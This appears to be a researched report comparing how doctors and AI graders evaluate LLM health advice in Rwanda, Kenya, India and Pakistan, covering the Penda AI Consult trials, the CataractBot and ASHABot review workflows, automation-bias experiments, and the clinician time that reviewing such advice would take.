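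The doctors were relatively generous to human answers, which Williams and colleagues call a bias towards fellow humans. They still scored those answers lowest, so presumably they just marked them down less than the model graders did. The doctors may have been loyal to other humans, or they may have recognised sound advice in a short answer.

Four of the five graders gave scores that differed more from the doctors' scores in Kinyarwanda. The gap grew most for MedGemma and very little for Claude. This matters because community health workers would ask most of their questions in Kinyarwanda.

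These results are worse than GPT-4.1's when it graded HealthBench. Williams and colleagues suggest that the type of rubric may explain the difference. HealthBench's criteria are specific and either met or not, while the Rwandan graders had to decide whether an answer deserved a 3 or a 4 for local context. Specific criteria are easier to apply, but clinicians have to write them in advance for each case, so a new question from a village has none.

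The prompt was also simple. Williams and colleagues think that adding Rwandan guidelines and worked examples might narrow the gap, and newer models may do better. They also question whether agreement with doctors is the right goal, since a model that disagrees with them could be right.

Claude, the most expensive AI grader, cost about 12 cents per answer in Kinyarwanda, which Williams and colleagues describe as 75 times cheaper than a doctor. If a doctor's grade cost $1.53, Claude was only about 13 times cheaper. Grading all 14.4 million answers with Claude would cost about $1.8 million a year, more than paying doctors $9.17 per answer to grade the 1% sample.

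Local doctors would still have to grade several hundred answers in each language, preferably with two doctors scoring each one, before an automated grader's scores could be checked against theirs. Developers could reuse the doctors' scores to test a new grader, as long as the answers and guidelines stayed similar. PATH recommends three independent raters for such work, whereas two scored each answer in Rwanda.

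Once the grader was running, doctors would have to read the answers it flagged. If it flagged 5%, that would be 720,000 answers a year, at a cost of $6.6 million at full price. Doctors would also have to read a sample of the answers it passed, to find the errors it missed. Williams and colleagues conclude that it would be premature to phase out human graders, though a panel of models might be good enough to rule out grossly unsuitable ones.

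### The unfinished test with real patients

*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a follow-up study that would use real consultations instead of written questions. In two other districts, Nyabihu and Musanze, 100 community health workers would record 800 consultations. GPT-4 would read a translated transcript of each one, decide whether to refer the patient, list five possible diagnoses and propose treatment. The health workers would never see its output, so it couldn't affect anyone's care.

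Twelve general practitioners in panels of three would judge the referral decisions of both the health worker and the model. They would judge first from the transcript alone, then again after learning how the patient was doing after five or fourteen days. The rubric would also cover whether the treatment plan suited the resources community health workers have, which fills a gap in the first study. However, the study plan excludes emergencies, where a missed referral does the most harm.

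The plan also appears to misread the earlier results. Menon and colleagues assume that community health workers refer correctly 73.3% of the time, the rate they attribute to general practitioners in the first study, though they accept that the true rate may be lower. But the first study graded written answers and didn't count correct referrals. The figure is probably the general practitioners' average grade for agreement with medical consensus, about 3.67, divided by five. By that method, the lowest possible grade would count as 20% correct. The researchers used the figure to choose the number of consultations, so the study may be more or less able to detect a difference than they expected.

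In July 2025, PATH promised results from the Rwandan study in September of that year (*New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*, 2025), but the published protocol later gave the date as December. A year after the launch, the project's web page (PATH, *Large language models for health equity*) still listed only the protocol and the press release for the study.

According to The Borgen Project, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that they would spend $50 million on AI tools for primary care workers in 1,000 clinics, starting in Rwanda.

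## Nairobi clinics, where a mixed panel and then a trial judged the same tool

In Nairobi, researchers have studied an AI tool in ordinary use, whereas the Rwandan doctors graded written answers. Penda Health, a private company with 16 primary care clinics in and around the city, built a language model into its patient records, and researchers evaluated it twice in 2025. First, physicians from several countries read visit notes and counted errors. Then a randomised trial followed patients for two weeks to see whether their treatment had failed. Because both studies covered the same tool and clinics, their results can be compared to judge how well expert ratings indicate benefit to patients.

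### How AI Consult works

Penda calls the tool AI Consult. Clinical officers see most of Penda's patients and type their notes during the visit. Each time an officer completes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves to another, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green means the model found no problem. Yellow marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red marks a serious concern and opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though she may then leave her plan unchanged.

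*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* gives the example of a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea. The laboratory had found no blood or parasites in the stool, but the officer prescribed metronidazole, a drug against certain bacteria and parasites, along with rehydration salts and zinc. The tool showed red because nothing in the notes justified the metronidazole, and the officer removed it from the prescription.

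GPT-4o had no special training for Kenya, but its instructions describe local diseases and Penda's own protocols, summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of notes that should get each colour. These instructions suit Nairobi but might not suit the rest of the country. Penda's officers often note that a sick child has not travelled to a malarial area, which is useful in a city with little malaria, but the feverish three-year-old at the dispensary in western Kenya lives in a malarial area.

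### What local staff found and corrected

The first version, from February 2024, worked only on request. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o and colleagues, 2026) describes a single button and a choice of up to four kinds of feedback. Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen visits in which officers had used it, scoring each output from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). Harm included unnecessary tests and treatment unsuited to the local setting. The team gave 64 outputs a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one visit had too few notes to judge. It found no harmful output, but with 99 outputs the true rate could still have been about 3%.

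Outside reviewers found more harm than Penda's audit, which found none in 99 outputs. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had 30 Kenyan doctors review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The doctors found a harmful recommendation in 115 records (7.8%) and rated 37 of these as major concerns. At a rate of 7.8%, an audit the size of Penda's would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding no harm. The outside doctors probably applied a stricter standard, since they counted advice as harmful if it left out an important possible diagnosis. Penda's team was also judging its own employer's tool. For major concerns alone, the difference could be luck, because at a rate of 2.5% about one such audit in twelve would find none.

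The outside doctors' count also depended on who reviewed the records, with one of the 30 doctors reporting 10 of the 37 major concerns. When Agweyu and colleagues rechecked the major cases, many turned out to be matters of judgement, and in most the model had overlooked or endorsed an error that was already in the officer's notes. The model's advice reduced the risk in only 22% of the records that began with a safety concern, while officers' final notes reflected 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%). The second finding is worrying but hard to interpret, because when the model endorses an existing error, an officer can "follow" the harmful advice by leaving her notes unchanged.

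Some of the model's errors came from a poor fit with the clinics, such as suggesting tests they did not have and drugs not on their lists. It interpreted "FGC", which the officers use for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi lies at about 1,800 metres, where healthy people have lower readings. A doctor who has only worked at sea level might have agreed with that warning.

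In January 2025 Penda introduced the version that runs by itself. Its staff had tested it heavily beforehand, and they kept changing it during the first month of use, after watching officers at every clinic and collecting their complaints.

| Problem | Correction |
|---|---|
| Advice asked for tests that the clinics lack | New instructions on what is available |
| Red alerts for details of the history that officers do not usually record | A more lenient threshold |
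| Need for a firm rule on missing vital signs | Examples that make a missing vital sign red |
| Advice arrived after the officer had explained her plan to the patient | A check as soon as she leaves each field |
| Closing one red alert set off a check of unfinished notes | The software ignores the closing of an alert |
| Slow replies when many officers used the tool at once | Faster code |

The second correction required local judgement. Penda's staff relaxed the threshold for alerts about missing history because acting on every one would have changed the officers' way of working too much. They did not think the alerts were unreasonable, and an outside expert might well have called them correct.

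Some of the tool's advice still did not suit the clinics after the corrections. Of the 57 officers who had the tool, 36 answered a survey at the end of the rollout. All 36 said the tool had improved their care, but some also asked for advice that used locally available drugs and for Kenyan guidance on meningitis and heart attacks. One reported getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything.

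### The panel of 108 physicians

OpenAI funded the first study and took part in the analysis. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics had the tool, while 49 colleagues worked without it. The study's reported total is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians from the network behind HealthBench, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They read the notes, test results, diagnosis and treatment, and scored four areas from 1 to 5, with a 1 or 2 counting as an error. They knew the visits took place in Kenyan primary care and what resources the clinics had, but nobody had told them about the tool.

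The table covers the main period, which began in March. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the study's reported reductions and number of visits per avoided error.

| Area | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
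| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7–18%) |

By these figures, the tool prevented a treatment error in about one in 14 visits. But Penda was also coaching the officers who had it. Starting in March, colleagues at each clinic promoted the tool, and Penda told each officer how often she had left a red alert unresolved compared with her peers. In February, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been due to chance. So the 13% reduction is the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

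The error rate above 50% may also reflect a panel that expected more than national guidelines require. Penda reports that an older system of automatic reminders had raised its officers' adherence to specific national guidelines to over 90%, although adherence and error rates measure different things.

The scoring guide reflects some local practice. For example, it gives the worst score for tests when a patient with fever who has travelled to a malarial area gets no malaria test, which is a sensible rule for Nairobi. It gives the same score when a young child with unexplained fever gets no urine test. Penda's clinics have laboratories that can do one, but a rural dispensary might have to fail this standard every day.

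### Kenyan raters and the others

Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits. The table shows how often their scores were within one point of each other, and the kappa for their agreement on whether there was an error. It also compares the physicians with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used as a model grader.

| Area | Two physicians within a point | Kappa | GPT-4.1 and a physician within a point | Kappa |
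|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 77.8% | 0.26 | 87.0% | 0.28 |
| Tests ordered | 66.0% | 0.29 | 65.1% | 0.27 |
| Diagnosis | 69.1% | 0.23 | 75.0% | 0.28 |
| Treatment | 67.1% | 0.22 | 75.6% | 0.35 |

Agreement between the physicians was low. Two people who picked scores at random would be within a point of each other 52% of the time. A kappa of 0.22 for treatment means the two physicians disagreed about whether there was an error in roughly four visits out of ten. They disagreed this much even though OpenAI had trained them by video call, held regular question sessions and given them model answers for every score.

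Random disagreement among raters does not invalidate the reductions, because it affects visits with and without the tool alike and, over thousands of ratings, tends to make a real difference look smaller. But a bias that many raters share would not average out, and foreign physicians could share one about Kenyan practice.

The study pools all 108 physicians in its results and its analysis of agreement. It does not compare the Kenyans with the rest, though the ratings could have supported a comparison. If the physicians shared the work equally and were paired at random, about 100 of the 1,387 visits had two Kenyan raters, 550 had one and 740 had none. In the 550 mixed pairs, a Kenyan and a foreign physician read the same notes. If one group found treatment errors eight percentage points more often than the other, comparing their ratings in those pairs would probably have shown the difference.

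A gap of that kind could have two causes. Foreign physicians might be stricter about every visit, for instance by objecting to a drug that Kenyan doctors accept as the usual choice. That would raise the error rates of both groups of officers and leave the comparison between them mostly intact. More seriously, foreign physicians might have favored the changes GPT-4o encouraged, because much of its training data was the same kind of medical writing they had studied. The benefit would then look larger to them than to the Kenyans.

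To separate the two, the researchers would have to compare the reduction in errors calculated from the Kenyans' ratings alone with the reduction calculated from everyone else's. A close match would be useful evidence that outsiders who know a clinic's resources can share the work of local reviewers. But this evidence would apply only to raters who had studied the same model answers, which three of the investigators had agreed on, and studying them may have reduced any national differences.

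### Why GPT-4.1 found a larger benefit

GPT-4.1 applied the same scoring guide to all the visits and found larger reductions than the physicians did in three of the four areas: 47% against 32% for history, 19% against 16% for diagnosis, and 21.5% against 13% for treatment. For tests, both found about 10%. GPT-4.1 also agreed with the physicians more often than they agreed with each other, except on tests, where the right choice depends heavily on what a clinic can do. On tests it agreed with them slightly less often, while o3, another OpenAI model that rated the visits, agreed with them slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

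A more consistent grader may come closer to the true effect because its scores contain less noise. Its scores may also reflect the same preferences as the tool's feedback. Officers revised their notes until GPT-4o no longer flagged problems, and then a model from the same company graded those notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* raises this possibility as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

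Part of the gap between GPT-4.1's ratings and the physicians' comes from the statistical method. After one adjustment for clinic, patient and the many visits handled by each officer, the reduction in treatment errors based on GPT-4.1's ratings drops from 21.5% to 12.8%, close to the physicians' adjusted figure of 12.2%. A second method leaves it at 20%. For history, GPT-4.1's ratings still show the larger effect after either adjustment. It is therefore fairly certain that the model's ratings show more benefit than the physicians' in how officers write their notes, but much less certain in how they treat patients.

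Both kinds of rater saw only the notes, which is a limitation for any tool that changes how people write. By the end of the study, the typical note had 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. If an officer sees pus on a child's tonsils and prescribes an antibiotic without recording the pus, a rater will probably mark the antibiotic as unjustified. If the tool prompts her to describe the throat, the error disappears from the ratings, but the child gets the same drug. Some of the improvement was certainly real, because officers also removed drugs that patients did not need, but the ratings cannot separate better treatment from fuller notes.

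When Penda called patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of the patients answered.

### The randomised trial

The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the work. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

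The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51) and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool called the patients on days 3 and 14. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem, such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

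Six family physicians decided which events counted. Unlike the first panel, this one consisted entirely of physicians registered in Kenya with 10 to 16 years of clinical experience there. The paper does not name their workplaces, but the description matches the six who graded the answers to Kenyan nurses' questions for Mwaniki and colleagues, so they may be the same people. Two of them judged each event independently, without knowing whether the officer had used the tool, and a third decided if they could not agree.

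| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went to hospital | 14 | 17 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the other group.

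This can reverse a result. In a made-up example, the tool lowers the failure rate from 3% to 2.5% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.8% at another. If three quarters of the patients seen with the tool attend the first clinic and three quarters of those seen without it attend the second, the overall failure rate is 2.1% with the tool and 1.5% without it, even though the tool helped at both clinics.

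The adjusted estimate is about five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the interval runs from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest.

### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The Kenyan panel also rated the notes of 2,000 visits, and here the tool had a clear effect. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the completeness of the notes and the treatment plan. The mixed panel had found improvements in the same areas, so those improvements did not just reflect foreign raters' preferences.

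But the trial also measured specific decisions, and most barely changed. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Officers diagnosed new high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with the tool and 5.5% without it. They prescribed malaria drugs without a positive test to six patients with the tool and seven without. Several of these groups were too small to show a modest change. The average patient's antibiotic bill fell by 15 cents, nearly four times the model's 4-cent cost. Prescribing therefore did change somewhat, perhaps towards cheaper drugs.

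The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in 28% of cases. If these physicians were right, much of the tool's good advice could not help patients because officers did not act on it.

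The trial also had no equivalent of the earlier coaching. It added no incentives to use the tool, because the researchers wanted to measure its effect in routine care. Many officers in the group without the tool had probably used it before, since the first version was available across the network in 2024 and half of the officers at most clinics had the second version until four days before the trial. They may have kept habits they learned from it. In the first study, the share of visits whose first check came up red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests that they had begun to avoid the errors it flagged. Earlier use would make the two groups in the trial more alike and the tool look less effective.

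### Expert ratings and patients' recovery

The two studies are consistent with each other. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If failures fell by the same 13% as treatment errors did in the first study, the rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%. A trial of this size would have had roughly a one in eight chance of detecting that drop. Even if the tool had prevented a quarter of failures, the chance would have been only about one in three.

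A trial would need about 140,000 patients to detect a 13% reduction reliably, based on the standard sample-size formula and this trial's allowances for clustering and patients lost to follow-up. Enrolling them at this trial's pace would take more than three years, and the model would be long out of date by then. Two academics who examined a possible extension for the trial's sponsor also found that detecting modest effects on deaths and hospital stays would require more than 100,000 patients. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

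Even so, the trial limits how much benefit the ratings can represent. In the first study, the tool prevented a treatment error in about 72 of every 1,000 visits. The most favourable end of the trial's interval is 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If the tool improved treatment equally in both studies, preventing one failure within two weeks took at least five or six avoided errors, and about 14 at the trial's central estimate.

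A ratio like this is plausible in primary care. Most patients with a cold recover with or without an antibiotic, yet the scoring guide gives an unnecessary antibiotic prescription the lowest score. The ratings also cover harms that a two-week trial would miss. Overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that may harm other people years later, and a child with untreated anaemia may seem well on day 14. A rating can accurately reflect the quality of care and still be a poor predictor of short-term recovery.

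The most direct test is whether patients do worse after visits that experts rate badly. In the first study's one result of this kind, patients whom the panel thought had received unsuitable drugs were less likely, not more, to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than patients who had received only suitable ones (12.3%). Penda and OpenAI suggest that patients were more satisfied when they left with medicine, whether or not they needed it. Seeking care elsewhere is therefore a poor measure of whether treatment worked.

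The trial's records would allow a better test without enrolling anyone new. Physicians who did not know the outcomes could rate the notes from all 196 visits that ended in treatment failure and from 400 that did not. If they found no more errors in the first group than in the second, a health ministry would have little reason to use such ratings to predict whether patients will recover.

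## Doctors in India and Pakistan checking AI advice

The physicians who rated the Nairobi visits read the notes after the patients had gone home, too late to correct anything. In India, health staff check answers from two chatbots while people are using the chatbots. Microsoft Research in Bengaluru developed both with local partners. They run on WhatsApp and use GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed. CataractBot sends every medical or practical answer to a doctor or a hospital coordinator, while ASHABot sends nurses only the questions it can't answer. Neither project measured how often staff approve wrong answers. A team in Pakistan has come closer to measuring this by giving doctors advice containing deliberate errors.

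### A cataract patient's question

In *CataractBot*, Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) describe a chatbot they designed with Sankara Eye Hospital in Bengaluru. A patient about to have surgery, or a relative, can type or speak a question in English, Hindi, Kannada, Tamil or Telugu, such as when the patient can wash their hair afterwards. The software translates the question into English, finds the three most relevant passages in the hospital's own documents and has GPT-4 write an answer from those passages alone. If they don't contain the answer, the chatbot replies that it doesn't know. The reply arrives in about ten seconds, with a question mark to show that nobody has checked it.

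His surgeon then receives the question and the answer on her phone, and the chatbot asks her whether the answer is accurate and complete. If she taps "Yes", the question mark the patient sees turns into a green tick. If she taps "No", it turns into a red cross and she types a correction, which can be in shorthand. GPT-4 uses the correction to write a new answer, which goes to the patient without her reviewing it again. A patient coordinator checks answers about schedules or insurance in the same way.

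If the surgeon doesn't reply within three hours, a second doctor gets the question too. After six hours, both doctors get a reminder, and from then on the question appears in a list of overdue questions they receive three times a day. If neither replies, the patient has only the unchecked answer.

Each evening a senior surgeon reviews the day's corrections and decides which ones should enter the knowledge base, the documents that the chatbot searches. She leaves out those that apply to a single patient, such as a time to arrive at the hospital. The software adds the rest overnight and gives them priority over older documents.

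### The work of checking 1,797 answers

*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) covers 24 weeks of the system's use. During that period, 318 patients and relatives sent 1,992 messages, of which 1,797 were questions. Five doctors and two coordinators checked the system's answers. The counts in the table were calculated from the study's totals and percentages.

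| What happened to the answer | Medical questions | Practical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1,065 | 282 |
| Marked wrong or incomplete, then corrected | 187 | 114 |
| Marked wrong or incomplete, never corrected | 8 | 10 |
| Never checked | 8 | 123 |
| Total | 1,268 | 529 |

The staff resolved nearly all the medical answers but only three quarters of the practical ones. Most of the unresolved answers came on the day before surgery, when patients repeatedly asked what time to come in. The chatbot had no access to the schedule, and answering one patient did not save a coordinator any work on the next.

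The checking took little time. One doctor in an earlier pilot estimated 15 to 20 seconds per answer, and in the larger study the staff took an average of 1.6 minutes to write a correction. At that pace, the seven staff members spent about 15 to 17 hours in total over 24 weeks, not counting the senior surgeon's editing.

Patients waited much longer, 160 minutes on average, because the doctors were operating or seeing other patients. Just over half of the medical questions also went to the second doctor. In the pilot, a relative asking about eye drops due every two hours pointed out that a later reply was no use. Ramjee and colleagues chose cataract surgery partly because it is a low-risk setting for trying the idea. For the feverish child at the Kenyan dispensary, a correction that took nearly three hours could arrive after her mother had taken her home without a malaria test.

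As the knowledge base grew, the share of answers the staff approved rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four. Some of this rise could have come from staff getting used to tapping "Yes", but that can't explain why the share of "I don't know" replies also fell by about 8 percentage points.

Staff still checked every new answer, so the number of checks didn't fall. At the average volume of 300 answers every four weeks, the higher approval rate would mean about 57 fewer corrections, or an hour and a half less typing. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest reusing answers that doctors have repeatedly approved, which would also reduce the number of checks.

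### Corrections that depend on the surgeon

The hospital's documents contained much of the local knowledge from the start. The doctors had explained that they often prefer a cheaper operation, done by hand through a small cut, to the ultrasound method that is common worldwide. Patients also ask about Indian food and when they can resume ayurvedic nasal treatments, questions that a general model might handle poorly.

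Sachdeva and colleagues sorted the later corrections by type but didn't count how many concerned local practice. About two thirds of the corrections to medical answers added missing information, and only 8% changed a fact. Several of the factual changes reflected one surgeon's preference. The chatbot told a patient to continue a normal diet, but a doctor advised against oily food because it could cause coughing and strain the eyes. When someone asked about using a sewing machine, the operating doctor said to wait a month, and the senior surgeon changed this to about three weeks for the knowledge base.

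The hair-washing question had no settled answer either. One doctor approved "10 days", another corrected it to two weeks, and both figures ended up in the knowledge base. The chatbot then gave some patients one figure and some the other, and doctors kept correcting it to the one they preferred. Sachdeva and colleagues propose giving each doctor a separate section of the knowledge base. That would end the contradictions, although patients of different surgeons at the same hospital would still get different advice. Local practice can evidently vary even within a hospital, so some corrections will continue however long the system runs.

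The doctors may have made few factual corrections because the answers were accurate, which is plausible for a chatbot that draws only on the hospital's own documents, or because they missed errors. They missed at least one in the pilot, when the senior surgeon approved a hospital telephone number with an extra digit. The chatbot gave the number to three people before anyone fixed it. A green tick makes an error like this more harmful, because several users said they trusted an answer because of the tick.

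### Nurse-midwives in Rajasthan

*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot design with far fewer checks. India has nearly a million ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), community health workers who start with three to four weeks of training. Their supervisors, auxiliary nurse-midwives, have 18 months of training. The researchers and Khushi Baby, a nonprofit in Rajasthan, gave the chatbot to 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in Salumbar district for 107 days in 2024.

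GPT-4 answers from government guidelines and the ASHA handbooks, and nobody checks these answers. If it finds no answer there, it tells the ASHA and sends the question to several nurse-midwives. Once at least three reply with relevant answers, the software combines the answers into one, using a majority vote if they conflict, and sends it to the ASHA. Doctors on the research team decide whether to add the combined answer to the knowledge base.

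| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Clinical questions from ASHAs | 1,612 |
| Questions the chatbot couldn't answer | 264 |
| Requests sent to nurse-midwives | 6,915 |
| Requests they accepted | 1,491 |
| Replies they sent | 788 |
| Questions that got an agreed answer | 19 |

The 19 agreed answers took an average of 59 hours, and by then the ASHAs had usually asked someone else. The rule of three made each answer safer but used up scarce replies, since each question received only 2.3 on average. It also generated many messages, about four requests a day for each nurse-midwife.

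The nurse-midwives got no extra pay or time for this work. Some found the questions too basic. Others ignored questions they couldn't answer, because they didn't want a record of what they didn't know. Speech recognition errors also caused problems. In one case, BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, was transcribed as "BCC", and a nurse-midwife skipped the question because she thought BCC was a vaccine she had never heard of. The nurse-midwives also couldn't ask the ASHA for details, such as whether a dose was for a mother or a newborn. The doctors in Bengaluru replied far more reliably, but most of the time they only had to tap "Yes", and the questions came from their own patients.

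More staff would help only up to a point. If all of India's ASHAs asked questions at the same rate, nurse-midwives would receive over 120,000 a day, and India has about 12 nurses and midwives per 10,000 people.

The more serious weakness is that answers reach a nurse only when the software detects a gap, so nurses never see the wrong answers that GPT-4 gives with confidence. Before the launch, Khushi Baby's field staff judged 9 of 299 answers inaccurate (3%), while one of two doctors who reviewed answers put their accuracy at only 85%. The samples differed, but the doctor may well have noticed errors that the field staff couldn't. If 3% to 15% of the 1,348 answers that nobody checked during the trial were inaccurate, the ASHAs received about 40 to 200 inaccurate answers.

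One ASHA had accidentally swapped the vaccines for two babies, aged two and a half and three and a half months. The chatbot told her that the babies could have the missed vaccines the following month. She was relieved and said she would otherwise have kept visiting their homes to check that they were well. The advice may have been right, but it replaced those visits, and no nurse saw it. Field staff had warned the ASHAs during a training session of about 15 minutes that the chatbot could be wrong, but Ramjee and colleagues found that some still relied on it too much.

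A nurse's check wouldn't always have improved the advice. The chatbot told one ASHA that women should take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. She believed they should take them at night after food, and her nurse-midwife agreed. Ramjee and colleagues count the chatbot's answer as correct. Iron is absorbed better on an empty stomach but can also cause more nausea that way, so the nurse-midwife may have had a practical reason for her advice.

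### Good advice and bad advice in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), and his colleagues first tested whether AI advice helped doctors. They then measured how well doctors cope with errors in AI advice, which requires researchers to know in advance which answers are wrong.

In the first trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes. About half could consult GPT-4o as well as their usual sources. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for the others, and took about as long over each case. The trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and according to LUMS, *Nature Health* has published it.

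An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues found almost no benefit from GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The Pakistani doctors started from a much lower score, so they had more room to improve, although the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty. All the Pakistani doctors had also been trained to use language models. The preprint concludes that this training is critical, but both groups received it, so the Pakistani trial measured only the effect of access to GPT-4o.

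In both trials, the model alone did better than doctors who could consult it; in Pakistan, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The doctors must have overruled some of its good advice or never asked for it. A clinician's review can therefore make an AI's answer worse as well as better.

The second trial, from June to August 2025, tested how doctors respond to bad AI advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol, and the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six cases and could choose to read GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted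 errors into three of the six recommendations.

| Average over all six cases | No planted errors | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages understate the effect, because half of the cases in the second column had sound advice. If the doctors did as well on those cases as the other group did, they got the first diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Some of them hadn't read the bad advice. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

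The preprint attributes the whole drop to automation bias, but the comparison can't establish that. The other group had correct advice, so even a doctor who spotted every planted error and then worked alone would have been at a disadvantage. Some of the drop may therefore come from lacking correct advice. A third group with no AI advice would separate the two effects, as would counting how often doctors wrote down the planted diagnosis. The result is worrying for a health ministry either way, because trained doctors with about 12 minutes per case did not reliably make up for bad advice.

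The same method would work in Bengaluru, where the hospital currently knows that doctors looked at the answers but not how many errors they caught. Researchers could invent patient questions, plant errors in the answers and send them to the doctors but not to patients. A hundred such answers would be enough to estimate the share of errors the doctors catch to within about ten percentage points, and checking them would take the doctors roughly two hours in total. Cataract questions are simpler than the Pakistani cases, so the doctors might catch nearly everything, even in 20 seconds per answer.

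### A traffic light from three other models

In June 2026 Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted a third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested a change to how the advice was displayed. In it, 72 doctors with AI training received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with serious errors in three of them. Half of the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

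The doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or very small. They got the general warning and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

The light may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. The researchers put their errors into ChatGPT's advice by hand, so the other three models were unlikely to make the same ones. But models trained on much the same foreign medical writing may all make the same real mistake about local practice. If Pakistan's guideline had changed its first-line drug for an infection and none of the three models reflected the change, all of them could rate the old drug highly, and the doctor would see a green light beside it.

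A doctor in Lahore might notice that error anyway, since she prescribes the new drug every week. These trials planted errors in diagnostic advice, so the results don't show whether local doctors are better at spotting drug errors than diagnostic errors. Researchers could find out by planting both kinds of error and giving the same cases to doctors in Lahore and London.

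## What hiring clinicians as reviewers takes from a health system

Every check described so far uses a clinician's time. In a country with few clinicians, that time may come out of patient care, so how much the health system loses depends on what the reviewer would otherwise have been doing. Health ministries faced this problem in the 2000s, when donors' HIV programmes hired experienced doctors and nurses away from public hospitals in sub-Saharan Africa. Researchers recorded where those staff went.

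### How many doctors the work would take

The table is an illustration that assumes grading a test case takes 20 minutes, checking an answer in use takes five, and a full-time year is 1,700 hours. It also assumes that the AI system gives 15 million answers a year, slightly more than the estimate for Rwanda's community health workers, and that the country has 1,400 physicians. The last column uses Rwanda's 2,163 physicians instead.

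| Work | Hours | Full-time equivalents | Share of 1,400 physicians | Share of Rwanda's doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading 500 test cases twice | 333 | 0.2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Checking 460 answers from each of 30 districts twice | 2,300 | 1.4 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Checking 10% of all answers once | 125,000 | 74 | 5% | 3% |
| Checking every answer once | 1,250,000 | 735 | 53% | 34% |

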